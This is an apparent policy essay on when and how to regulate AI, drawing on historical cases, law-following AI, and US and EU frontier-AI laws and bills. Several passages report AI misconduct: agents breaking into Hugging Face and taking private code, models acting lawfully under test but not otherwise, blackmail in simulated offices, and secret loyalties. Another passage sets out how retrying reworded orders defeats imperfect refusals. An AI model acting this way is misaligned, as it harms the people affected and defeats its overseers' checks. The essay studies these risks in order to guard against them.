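In an example with invented numbers, a licensing law cuts the risk from companies to 1% but raises the risk from the president to 7%, because he can now threaten every developer. The total risk rises to about 7.9%. If courts and an independent regulator controlled the licences, the risk from the president might rise only to 4%, and the total would fall to about 5%. The example shows how a law against misuse by companies can be worse than no law when the president controls its enforcement.

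This objection should change the design of early law more than any other. It is very strong against licences that the executive can refuse at will, vague emergency powers and exemptions for secret agencies. It does not support leaving controllers alone, because the state is one of them. Anyone who regards the state as the most dangerous controller should want firm limits on it before it misuses AI.

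Enforcement is safer when several bodies share it. Congress could give courts, its own inspectors and the states separate powers, so that a president could not disable them all with one order. Federal preemption could remove the states as a check. At a debate in December, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, said that Congress should match the strongest state protections instead of broadly eliminating them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

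### Resilience and existing law

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They prefer this to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because that would leave everyone dependent on those few and on one set of safeguards. They want governments to protect the free press, hire technical experts, build early-warning systems and help defenders use AI. Existing financial controls and safety regulations would still apply, and liability would play some part, although courts may find it hard to establish what caused a harm.

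Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is computer security. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years. Attackers could use them, but so could the engineers who repaired the software, and the engineers had better access to the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor propose similar precautions against biological attacks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

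The break-in at Hugging Face provides mixed evidence. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected that a system that broke laws to reach its goal would fail early tests, and that its owner would immediately shut it down and redesign it. But OpenAI missed warnings for weeks. Hugging Face's own defenders did lock out the remaining agents, as resilience is supposed to work, but only after the agents had taken private code.

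Resilience is harder to achieve against a president. A hospital can restore lost records from a backup, but a country has no similar way to restore a supreme court. A free press and independent judges make it harder to seize power, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to include democratic institutions in their plan. The law already forbids a president to arrest his opponents without cause, but it may not require robots to refuse if he orders them to make the arrests.

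Narayanan and Kapoor support several measures that would be early legal constraints if a legislature made them binding: transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, compulsory reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They also admit that governments have invested too little in resilience and that Congress has not acted even on measures both camps support. Waiting for a government to become more competent is risky if AI makes it less accountable in the meantime.

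### Expiry dates, thresholds and capability tests

One answer to the objection that lawmakers know too little is to give a law an expiry date. If a law lapses after three years, the legislature has to look at the evidence again before renewing it. Opponents of early law can use expiry dates too. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a proposed federal bill that would block state laws on how developers build models. The block would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

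Expiry dates also affect a government's powers differently from the limits on it. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 put an end date on several surveillance powers, but Congress kept renewing a well-known one covering business records until 2020. A government will usually ask to keep a power that is about to expire, whereas a president who wants a limit to lapse only has to persuade his party to do nothing. Powers that an early law gives to the executive should therefore expire, while its limits on the executive should stay in force until a legislature votes to remove them.

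Size thresholds are meant to spare small companies. A rule might apply only to models whose training takes more than a certain number of calculations, which developers can estimate before they begin. Casper and colleagues accept that this is a poor measure of danger but defend it for process rules, since wrongly covering a model usually leads, at worst, to some unnecessary paperwork. Wrongly banning a model would do much more damage.

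A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. A 2023 US executive order set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which was more than anyone had used, according to Lawfare at the time. As training methods improve, equally capable models fall below such a threshold unless a regulator lowers it. But a regulator who can lower it freely can also use it against a company the government dislikes.

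A rule triggered by measured capabilities avoids some of these problems. It could require stronger security once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, however much computing power went into training it. But METR has found that capabilities are harder to measure as models improve. A developer can also delay the test or use software that makes the model perform worse on it. Testing can itself do harm, since the attack on Hugging Face began during a test of what OpenAI's models could do.

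Thresholds based on size or capability do little to stop a government that doesn't need a frontier model. An agency with everyone's phone records could probably search them for political opponents using an older, smaller system that falls below either threshold. A law against that has to depend on what the agency does with the system and whom it targets.

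## What happened when earlier technologies were regulated early or late

Governments faced Collingridge's dilemma long before AI. Six earlier technologies offer a rough test of the arguments about when to regulate: blinding lasers, embryo research, gene splicing, biological weapons, steam engines on roads, and the internet.

### Lasers that blind

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use laser weapons against people. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that a few interested states opposed the idea and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross, her employer, then held four expert meetings to establish what a battlefield laser would do to an eye. Governments therefore had good medical evidence before almost anyone had used one.

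Most governments remained indifferent to blinding laser weapons until 1995. That spring Norinco, a Chinese company, advertised a portable laser for injuring enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind someone a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary in July. On 1 September the Pentagon announced that it would support a ban. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, called this a "stunning reversal" of a 22-year-old policy. On 13 October states adopted the protocol banning blinding lasers.

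The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide weapons, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. Stop Killer Robots (2014) credits this narrow scope with helping to win over the major military powers. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require inspections. Crootof (2015) points out in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that armies gave up little, because a laser that only dazzles can often do the same job. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* discusses an anomaly the ban left in place, which is that an army may burn a soldier to death with a laser but may not set out to blind him.

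By July 2024, 110 states had joined the protocol on blinding laser weapons, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, and Crootof wrote in 2015 that none had ever broken it. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* says that nobody has ever produced the weapons, which is hard to reconcile with Doswald-Beck's report that British warships carried a blinding laser in the early 1980s. The protocol may deserve less credit than its record suggests, because the Pentagon ordered the Army to end its laser rifle programme on 5 October 1995, before states had adopted the protocol and almost three years before it came into force.

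Human Rights Watch treats the ban on blinding lasers as a model for autonomous weapons, which it also wants to prohibit before armies come to rely on them. Crootof disagrees. She considers 12 features that make a ban more likely to succeed and finds that only public campaigning clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons, because armies already use some of them and find them uniquely effective. An article in Communications of the ACM adds that investigators can prove a laser blinded someone, whereas an army can add autonomy to almost any weapon and hide it. A robot soldier that will carry out illegal orders is also hard to identify, since it looks like any other until someone gives it an illegal order.

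### A limit nobody could reach

In 1984, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* explains that at about that age the embryo can no longer split into twins and the primitive streak appears, which marks the start of a stage that leads to organs and tissues. Warnock also wanted a number that was easy to enforce, and remarked that "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

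Parliament put the 14-day limit into law in 1990, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. Scientists gave up almost nothing at first. IBTimes UK's *UK Scientists Advocate for Comprehensive Review of 14-Day Rule on Embryo* describes the limit as largely theoretical at the time, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. The limit may even have saved embryo research. In 1985 members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 to advance a bill that would have banned nearly all of it, and the bill failed only because it ran out of time.

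The 14-day limit was first seriously tested in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. Both stopped before day 14, although British law bound only the Cambridge team and the New York team was following an international guideline. The rule has since become a greater burden on research. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that favours a longer limit, says the rule discourages even projects that would only approach day 14. The International Society for Stem Cell Research has relaxed its support for the rule. In 2024 the HFEA, Britain's fertility regulator, recommended changing the law to extend the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) sets out the ethical arguments for reviewing the rule.

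Like embryo laboratories, frontier AI developers are few, and a regulator can find them. But AI has no equivalent of the 14-day limit on embryo research. Embryos reach the primitive streak at about the same age in every laboratory, whereas a threshold based on the number of operations used to train a model becomes outdated as algorithms improve.

### Asilomar and the power of the purse

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, joins genes from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to combine genes from a bacterium with those of a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object that the work might put dangerous genes into a microbe that lives in the human gut (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). In 1974 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to such experiments. In February 1975 about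 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume work under strict rules for containing the organisms.

They did not know how dangerous the work was. Philippe Kourilsky, who attended, later asked how anyone could have found out "without taking a minimum of risk". Donald Fredrickson, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, thought the restrictions made it harder to measure the hazards they were meant to contain.

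The NIH turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines in June 1976. These bound only scientists with federal money, who were most of the people in the field. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without permission. The NIH restricted his existing grants and for three years made it harder for him to win new ones. Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted their plans voluntarily.

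Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) recounts that the feared dangers did not appear and the NIH relaxed the rules as experience accumulated. By about 1982, little central oversight remained. In his foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. Walters served on the committee that oversaw the guidelines, so he had some reason to judge the episode kindly. But he criticizes the 1976 version for lacking a clear procedure for revision, which made proposals to update the guidelines look like attempts to break them.

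In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) cite the guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scientists who agreed to the rules depended on an agency that could cut off their funding. Private investors fund most frontier AI, so no public agency can threaten its developers in the same way. But AI developers face uncertainty like that of the scientists in 1975, and the same risk that a test will itself do harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

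### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile purposes. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all worked on biological weapons by then, and Japan had used them in China during the Second World War, so the convention was early only in the sense that no major power yet relied on them. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons.

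The Biological Weapons Convention was drafted broadly enough to cover germs and toxins made by gene splicing, which scientists first achieved soon afterwards. It applies to germs and toxins of any origin, if their type and quantity have no peaceful justification. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) recommends this approach for new weapons, because rules based on a weapon's purpose go out of date more slowly than rules based on technical details. But the convention did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

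The United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons, while the Soviet Union expanded its programme. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how the Soviet Union hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and employed tens of thousands of people. While American university laboratories followed the NIH guidelines, Soviet weapons scientists used gene splicing to try to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

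In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. A senior scientist from Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Negotiators tried from 1995 to 2001 to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected their draft.

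A model with a secret loyalty is more like a Soviet pathogen than a blinding laser, because it would be hard for outsiders to detect. Satellites can photograph a data centre and analysts can estimate its electricity use, but neither the photographs nor the estimates show what its owner is training there. A government could also describe dangerous AI work as defensive, as it could with research on germs.

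### How much did the red flag matter?

Opponents of early regulation often cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. It limited steam vehicles on roads to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a crew of at least three, one of whom walked 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament was regulating machines it knew, traction engines weighing several tons that already frightened horses and damaged roads and bridges. Its mistake was to cover every vehicle not driven by animal power, so when light petrol cars arrived 20 years later, the law treated them like traction engines.

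The law did hinder some inventors. Edward Butler, who had built a petrol-driven tricycle, wrote in 1890 that he had given up developing it because the authorities would not accept it on the roads. Breaches were easy to see. In 1895 police stopped a car belonging to another inventor, John Henry Knight, and magistrates imposed a fine.

Britain's Red Flag Act probably delayed motoring there, but the popular story exaggerates the harm, and the Act is poor evidence that an early rule can do lasting damage to an industry. Parliament dropped the national requirement for a red flag in 1878, before Karl Benz built his first car, though someone still had to walk ahead of the vehicle. In 1896 it exempted light vehicles and allowed speeds of up to 14 miles an hour, so the law could have held back petrol cars for only about ten years. The United States had no such national law, yet its companies made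 hardly any cars before 1896. By 1913 Britain was making about 34,000 vehicles a year, fewer than France's 45,000 but more than Germany, where Benz had started. The economic historian S. B. Saul, in *The Motor Industry in Britain to 1914* (1962), blamed the British industry's weaknesses largely on engineers who cared more about the product than about making it cheaply.

It is better evidence that a broad definition can make a law cover harmless products. AI is at least as general a technology as the engine, and a law written for today's largest models could restrict harmless products in 2040.

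### Light rules for the internet

In 1995, when about one American adult in seven used the internet, nobody knew what kind of businesses it would support. The federal government decided to impose few special rules. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. In its 1997 policy on electronic commerce, the Clinton administration said the private sector should lead. Ordinary laws against fraud and monopoly still applied, and in 1998 Congress added privacy protections for children under 13.

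In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), the legal scholar Anupam Chander argued that such choices explain much of American companies' success against their European and Asian rivals. He may be right, though American companies also had more venture capital and a huge home market. Either way, billions of people benefit from services that stricter rules might have delayed.

The harms took longer to become clear. Companies built their businesses on personal data, and 25 years later Congress still had not passed a general privacy law. The government obtained some of this data through PRISM and bought some from location brokers. In 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The law he applied dated from 1890, but Google was 26 years old by the time he ruled, and in 2025 he declined to make it sell Chrome. Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018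 to help victims of sex trafficking, but left most of it in place.

The internet is the closest of the six cases to commercial AI, because both have enormous economic value and involve several of the same companies. Its history supports the argument that a technology becomes harder to control once people depend on it. It also shows what a legislature might give up by regulating too soon.

### Was it the timing?

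The main differences between the cases are as follows.

| Technology | Value of what the rule restricted | Definition | Breaches | Did those bound obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | Narrow | Visible after use | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Embryo research | Low at first, now higher | Narrow | Inspectors can find them | Yes |
| Gene splicing | High | Detailed | Risky for anyone who relied on grants | Mostly |
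| Biological weapons | Low to the United States, high to the Soviet Union | Broad but clear | Easy to hide | The Soviet Union did not |
| Road locomotives | Higher once light cars existed | Too broad | Obvious | Mostly |
| The internet | High | Few special rules | Often hard to see | Google broke an older law |

Early action alone does not explain why some regulations succeeded. The ban on biological weapons came before any major power relied on them, yet it failed in the most important case. A technology's low value explains more of the successes, but gene splicing was valuable and most scientists still followed the guidelines on it. They did so partly because the guidelines delayed most experiments instead of banning them permanently.

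The most instructive comparison is between the bans on blinding laser weapons and biological weapons. Neither ban provided for inspections, and most states thought they were giving up little, but the Soviet Union, a powerful state, badly wanted biological weapons and could develop them in secret.

Regulating early may still have helped indirectly. Scharre and Lamberth note that a new weapon can be easier to ban because no army depends on it yet, though states may also hesitate to give up a weapon before they know its value. The American rifle laser might have survived if the Army had already trained thousands of soldiers to use it. Scientists might have fought the 14-day limit harder if they had already been growing embryos for 20 days. An early law can prevent this dependence, but it cannot reveal hidden violations.

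Early rules can also leave loopholes. In 1899 states banned shells whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have generally worked better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, such as the limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. Nobody could plausibly ban all military uses of AI, but a complete ban on a narrower category, such as robot soldiers that obey one person, is more plausible.

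These six cases cannot establish whether it is better to regulate early or late. People remember them because they were dramatic or because they suit an argument, and a fair sample would include rules that get little attention. Several possible causes of success also occur together, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Nobody knows whether armies would have adopted blinding lasers without the protocol, or whether American internet companies would have done as well under stricter privacy laws.

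### Rules and powerful holders

None of the six cases is a clear example of a rule stopping a powerful holder of a technology from doing something it was determined to do. The Soviet Union ignored the rule. American leaders gave up blinding lasers after changing their minds about them. Embryo researchers, molecular biologists and early motorists were much weaker than the governments that regulated them. Google was powerful, but a court ruled against it only after it had dominated its market for years.

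Scharre and Lamberth think that an agreement's legal status has little or no effect on whether states keep it. They argue that the main restraint on an army in war is the fear that its enemy will respond in kind. Nazi Germany used poison gas extensively, but never against powers that could retaliate with it. The Syrian president Bashar al-Assad used it against his own people, who could not retaliate in kind.

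A treaty modelled on arms control may not restrain a government's use of AI at home, because a president who uses robot soldiers against protesters need not fear that they will retaliate with robots of their own. The Chemical Weapons Convention already treats domestic force more leniently in at least one respect, since it lets police use tear gas on rioters but forbids armies to use it as a weapon of war.

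Domestic law has sometimes done better. The Dutch government stopped using SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud, when a court ordered it to. Campaigners knew the system existed and could challenge it in a court that ministers were willing to obey. Neither condition held in Sverdlovsk, where residents did not know what the laboratory in their city was making and no Soviet court would have closed it.

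## What the law can require of companies, governments and the systems themselves

Someone using AI to seize power would try to hide the plan and might ignore court rulings, so a legislature cannot rely on courts alone. The legislature can also place limits on the AI system, the company that builds it, and the government that uses it. Limits on the system would restore a check that is lost when machines replace soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Limits on companies apply earlier, when a developer could build a secret loyalty into a model. Limits on governments matter most when an elected leader tries to remove the checks on their power.

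### Why an agent may refuse an order

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed in the Fordham Law Review in 2025 that designers build AI agents to refuse to act illegally even when their controllers order it. They called this law-following AI, and they called the alternative "AI henchmen", which serve their controllers whether or not an order is legal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) sets out their argument before criticising it.

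The proposal extends an old rule about people. In ordinary law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. A lorry driver, for example, is the agent of the company that employs him. He must follow the company's instructions only if they are lawful, because otherwise anyone could escape a law by paying someone else to break it. If a manager orders him to tip chemicals into a river, he can refuse. If he obeys, a court can hold both him and the company responsible.

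Armies have a similar rule. In 1971 an American court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 civilians in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. He said he had been following orders, but an appeal court held that this was no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known that the orders were illegal.

O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that the law of agency assumes agents have "an independent obligation to follow the law". An AI agent currently has no such obligation because it is not a legal person. A controller who replaces a driver or a soldier with an AI agent therefore no longer needs a person who could go to prison for carrying out an illegal order.

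A legislature could impose the obligation on the AI agent directly. Hernandez Delgado points out that the law already does this with some things that are not legal persons. A claimant can sue a ship, and a Spanish investment fund needs a regulator's approval before it can operate and pays fines in its own name. An AI agent could also need a regulator's approval, subject to review after any major retraining, and could have its own pool of money to pay fines. This might work for a company's agents, but it would do little to stop a president, because the government would be paying fines to itself.

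The legislature could instead put the duty on people, by requiring developers to train agents to follow the law and forbidding anyone from knowingly using agents that don't. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) notes that even without such a law, designers can already build an agent to follow the rules that would bind a human doing the same job.

O'Keefe and his co-authors are strictest about governments. They would let an agency use AI agents for high-risk work only after the agents passed a test of whether they follow the law. Lawsuits are a poor substitute for this test, because citizens may never learn what an agency did, and even if they do, officials are immune from many claims.

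### An order to audit the president's opponents

American law already requires some officials to report an illegal request rather than carry it out. Since 1998 it has been a crime for the president, the vice-president or their staff to ask anyone at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, to audit a particular taxpayer. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing in the agency.

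Suppose that the IRS uses an AI agent to choose which tax returns to audit. A White House aide sends it the names of 40 people who gave money to the opposition party and tells it to audit them all. A law-following agent would respond as follows:

1. It compares the instruction with the law. The aide works for the president and has named particular taxpayers, so the order is plainly illegal.
2. It refuses to open the audits and tells the aide why.
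3. It reports the request to the inspector general and records it in a log that neither the White House nor the IRS can alter.

The aide might find another agent that obeys. As a remedy, O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest making official acts void if an AI agent performed them illegally. A donor who discovered the reason for her audit could then ask a court to cancel it.

The 1998 law does not clearly cover this case. It forbids requests to an "officer or employee" of the IRS, and an AI agent is neither. A prosecutor could argue that asking the agent is an indirect way of asking the officials who run it, which the law also forbids. But only officers and employees must report such requests, so if none of them saw the aide's message, nobody would have to report it. Many other laws probably have the same gap, because legislators assumed that a person would always receive the order.

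### Vague laws and convenient legal opinions

The 40 names make this case easy to judge. A cleverer aide would pick six charities that the opposition's donors tend to support, then tell the agent to audit everyone who had claimed a tax deduction for a gift to any of them. Because this order names no taxpayers, an agent that followed only the letter of the law might comply.

Hernandez Delgado thinks this is a serious problem for the proposal. Law-following AI is attractive partly because laws come from a democratic process, while a company's idea of good values does not. But an agent that follows the letter of the law may find a harmful way to satisfy it, and an agent that follows the spirit of the law must work out what the law is for, which takes the kind of moral judgement the proposal was meant to avoid. Kolt and colleagues list other choices designers must make, including which country's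 law the agent should follow, which areas of law matter, and how certain its compliance needs to be. Many crimes also depend on intent, and the agent may have no way to know why the aide picked those six charities.

People have to apply vague laws too, and the rule in Calley's case shows one way to do so. An agent could refuse only orders that are plainly illegal, and carry out doubtful ones while recording them for a court to review. This would not stop the charity audits, but it would stop robots from arresting a judge for ruling against the president. Most coups require some plainly illegal orders, but a leader who dismantles a democracy slowly may need very few, because he can change the law first.

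A leader may not even have to change the law to get a law-abiding AI agent to carry out abuses. In August 2002 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows, secretly concluded that the CIA could legally use waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel he is drowning. The department withdrew one of its main opinions on torture two years later. An AI agent that accepted the executive's legal advice would have had no reason to refuse. It would have been harder to mislead if it accepted only the judgments of independent courts, but no court had ruled on the question.

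AI could make it easier for those who control it to make laws that suit them. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce the law as well as obey it, and warns that legal doctrine could become more malleable as a result. A government might use one set of agents to draft an emergency regulation and a legal opinion supporting it, and another to enforce the regulation the same afternoon. An agent that follows the law gives no protection if it accepts any law its controller has just enacted. For example, such an agent would have carried out the laws that Hitler's cabinet passed without parliament under the Enabling Act of 1933.

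### Refusals that do not last

Even a well-drafted duty to refuse has no effect if the agent does not follow it. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it when unobserved. She cites experiments in which models behaved differently when they appeared to be under evaluation, or used blackmail in simulated offices despite explicit prohibitions. The experimenters designed those situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. But they show that an agent can pass a test of lawful behaviour without being reliably lawful. Her remedies include a standard test of legal compliance and continued monitoring after release.

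A controller can also retrain an agent to stop refusing. To detect this, an inspector could record a cryptographic hash of the approved model, a short code calculated from its weights. Changing even one weight changes the code, so the inspector can later check whether the agency is still running the approved version. However, she needs access to the agency's computers to do this, and the hash would not reveal whether the agency had changed the model's behaviour through its standing instructions.

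Persistence may be enough to get around an imperfect refusal. Suppose an agent refuses an illegal order 95% of the time and the aide can reword it and try again. The chance that he succeeds at least once in n attempts is

1 − 0.95<sup>n</sup>,

which is about 92% after 50 attempts. Training the agent to refuse 99% of the time lowers the figure only to about 40%. Now suppose that the agent still refuses 95% of the time but reports half of its refusals to someone who can stop the scheme. On each attempt the aide has a 5% chance of success and a 47.5% chance of exposure. The chance that he succeeds before anyone exposes him is

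0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.475) ≈ 9.5%,

however many times he tries. The numbers are only an illustration, and a wording that works once will probably work on every copy of the same model. Still, they suggest that a law should require agents to report illegal orders as well as refuse them.

An AI agent's report of an illegal order has to reach someone the controller cannot silence. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again. An agent's reports should therefore also go to a court or to members of both parties in the legislature.

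A president could attack the requirement itself. He could argue in court that Congress has no power to make the army's machines disobey their commander-in-chief, put his supporters in charge of approving agents, or persuade his party to exempt the army. Some of the worst orders would also be legal, such as buying location data to follow people to political meetings. Kolt and colleagues accept this limit. They call legal alignment, which means building AI systems to operate according to law, a "lower bound" and say it does not replace laws for the people who make and use AI. Law-following AI is best suited to stopping robot soldiers or automated officials from carrying out plainly illegal orders, provided someone outside the executive approves the agents and receives their reports.

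### What companies can be made to do

Rules for companies can work before anyone uses a disloyal model, because a company's leaders would have to train it first. Most proposals combine outside audits, reports of dangerous incidents and protection for whistleblowers. A few also limit how a company uses its models internally.

An audit could reveal a secret loyalty if the auditor can examine the training data and test the finished model. But an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after a huge accounting fraud.

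Congress may soon create a similar market. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House of Representatives. According to a summary by BillTrack50, the bill would require the largest developers to submit to continuing assessment by licensed "independent verification organizations". These auditors would be immune from most lawsuits over harms they had assessed, though people could still sue over a death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. PolicyRisk notes that the auditors' reports would also be exempt from freedom of information requests. Some secrecy is sensible, because a report might reveal how to attack a model. But lenient auditors would face little risk of lawsuits or public embarrassment, so the main deterrent would be the threat of losing their licence.

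Incident reports help against accidents, and could have alerted officials to the message boards that OpenAI's agents were using weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. They help much less against deliberate misuse, because a chief executive who has ordered a secret loyalty built into an AI system will not report it.

Whistleblower protection is the most useful of these measures against a company's own leaders, because an employee might report them, as long as the company still needs employees for the work. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lacked this protection. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. An earlier draft from the same two sponsors had protected whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion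 Draft* (2026).

Limits on internal use matter because a company could seize power with a model it never released. A law that applies only when a product goes on sale would not cover that model.

### Do current laws cover a company's own leaders?

Laws in Europe and several American states already impose some of these duties. The table compares three of them.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
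|---|---|---|---|
| Main models covered | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the heaviest duties for developers that earn over $500 million a year | Much the same as California |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
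| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations |

California's frontier safety law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. Illinois also has one, SB 315. Saxena reported in September that, according to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would turn all three laws into federal requirements.

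California requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model is likely to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with "no meaningful human oversight"; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

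The legislators wrote the middle category with autonomous models in mind. It covers an attack on a power station by a model acting on its own, but not the same attack planned by a chief executive who supervises the model throughout, because the model then has human oversight. The model also has not escaped anyone's control, so unless the chief executive uses a weapon of mass destruction, he could try to take over the country without creating a "catastrophic risk" under the law. Kolt and colleagues point out that New York's law also refers to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

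The chief executive would be committing serious crimes under other laws, but those laws mostly deal with him after he has acted. SB 53 requires companies to look for some dangers in advance, though not this one. The California law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government.

Some parts of SB 53 could still help. Developers must explain how they protect unreleased weights from tampering or theft by insiders as well as outsiders. They must also assess the risk from using their models internally and regularly send the state a summary. The largest developers must give certain employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers. To guard against misconduct by company leaders, they must withhold from a director any report accusing that director of wrongdoing. These protections mainly cover employees whose job is to manage safety risks, so an engineer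 who discovers a secret loyalty in a model may not be covered.

The European Union's broader definition covers foreseeable large-scale harm to public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which could include a developer's attempt to seize power. Developers must assess and reduce such risks, and European law protects employees who report violations. But the voluntary code of practice that most big developers use to show compliance singles out four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. How far the Act applies to a model that a company never puts on the market is also less clear.

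Legislators in California, New York and the European Union were mainly trying to prevent accidents, misuse by outsiders and loss of control. Small changes could extend their rules to misuse by a company's own leaders. Legislators could add attempts to gain illegitimate power to the list of catastrophic risks, require auditors to look for secret loyalties, and count crimes an AI commits even when humans are overseeing it.

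### Four proposals in Congress

Newer federal proposals go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress in early December. Anthropic has also sent members of Congress its own draft bill, which *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) summarises.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|
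| SAFE AI Act (draft by two Democrats and a Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | A Commerce Department regulator, which must approve each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised by Trahan) | Independent organisations | The government, but without binding safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request |

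The SAFE AI Act would do most against misuse by a company's leaders, because it requires tests before a company uses a model internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, make companies keep a set level of "meaningful human oversight". Its sponsors want this power mainly to control AI systems that design their successors, but it would also make it harder to build a secret loyalty into a model, because the people a company had to keep in its research programme would be potential whistleblowers. Hashim and colleagues object that most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months. However, the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

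That power is also the main danger in the three congressional bills. The commerce secretary serves the president, who could use the power against a developer that refuses to build what he wants. The risk is greatest under the MONITOR Act, because every release would need the Commerce Department's approval. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

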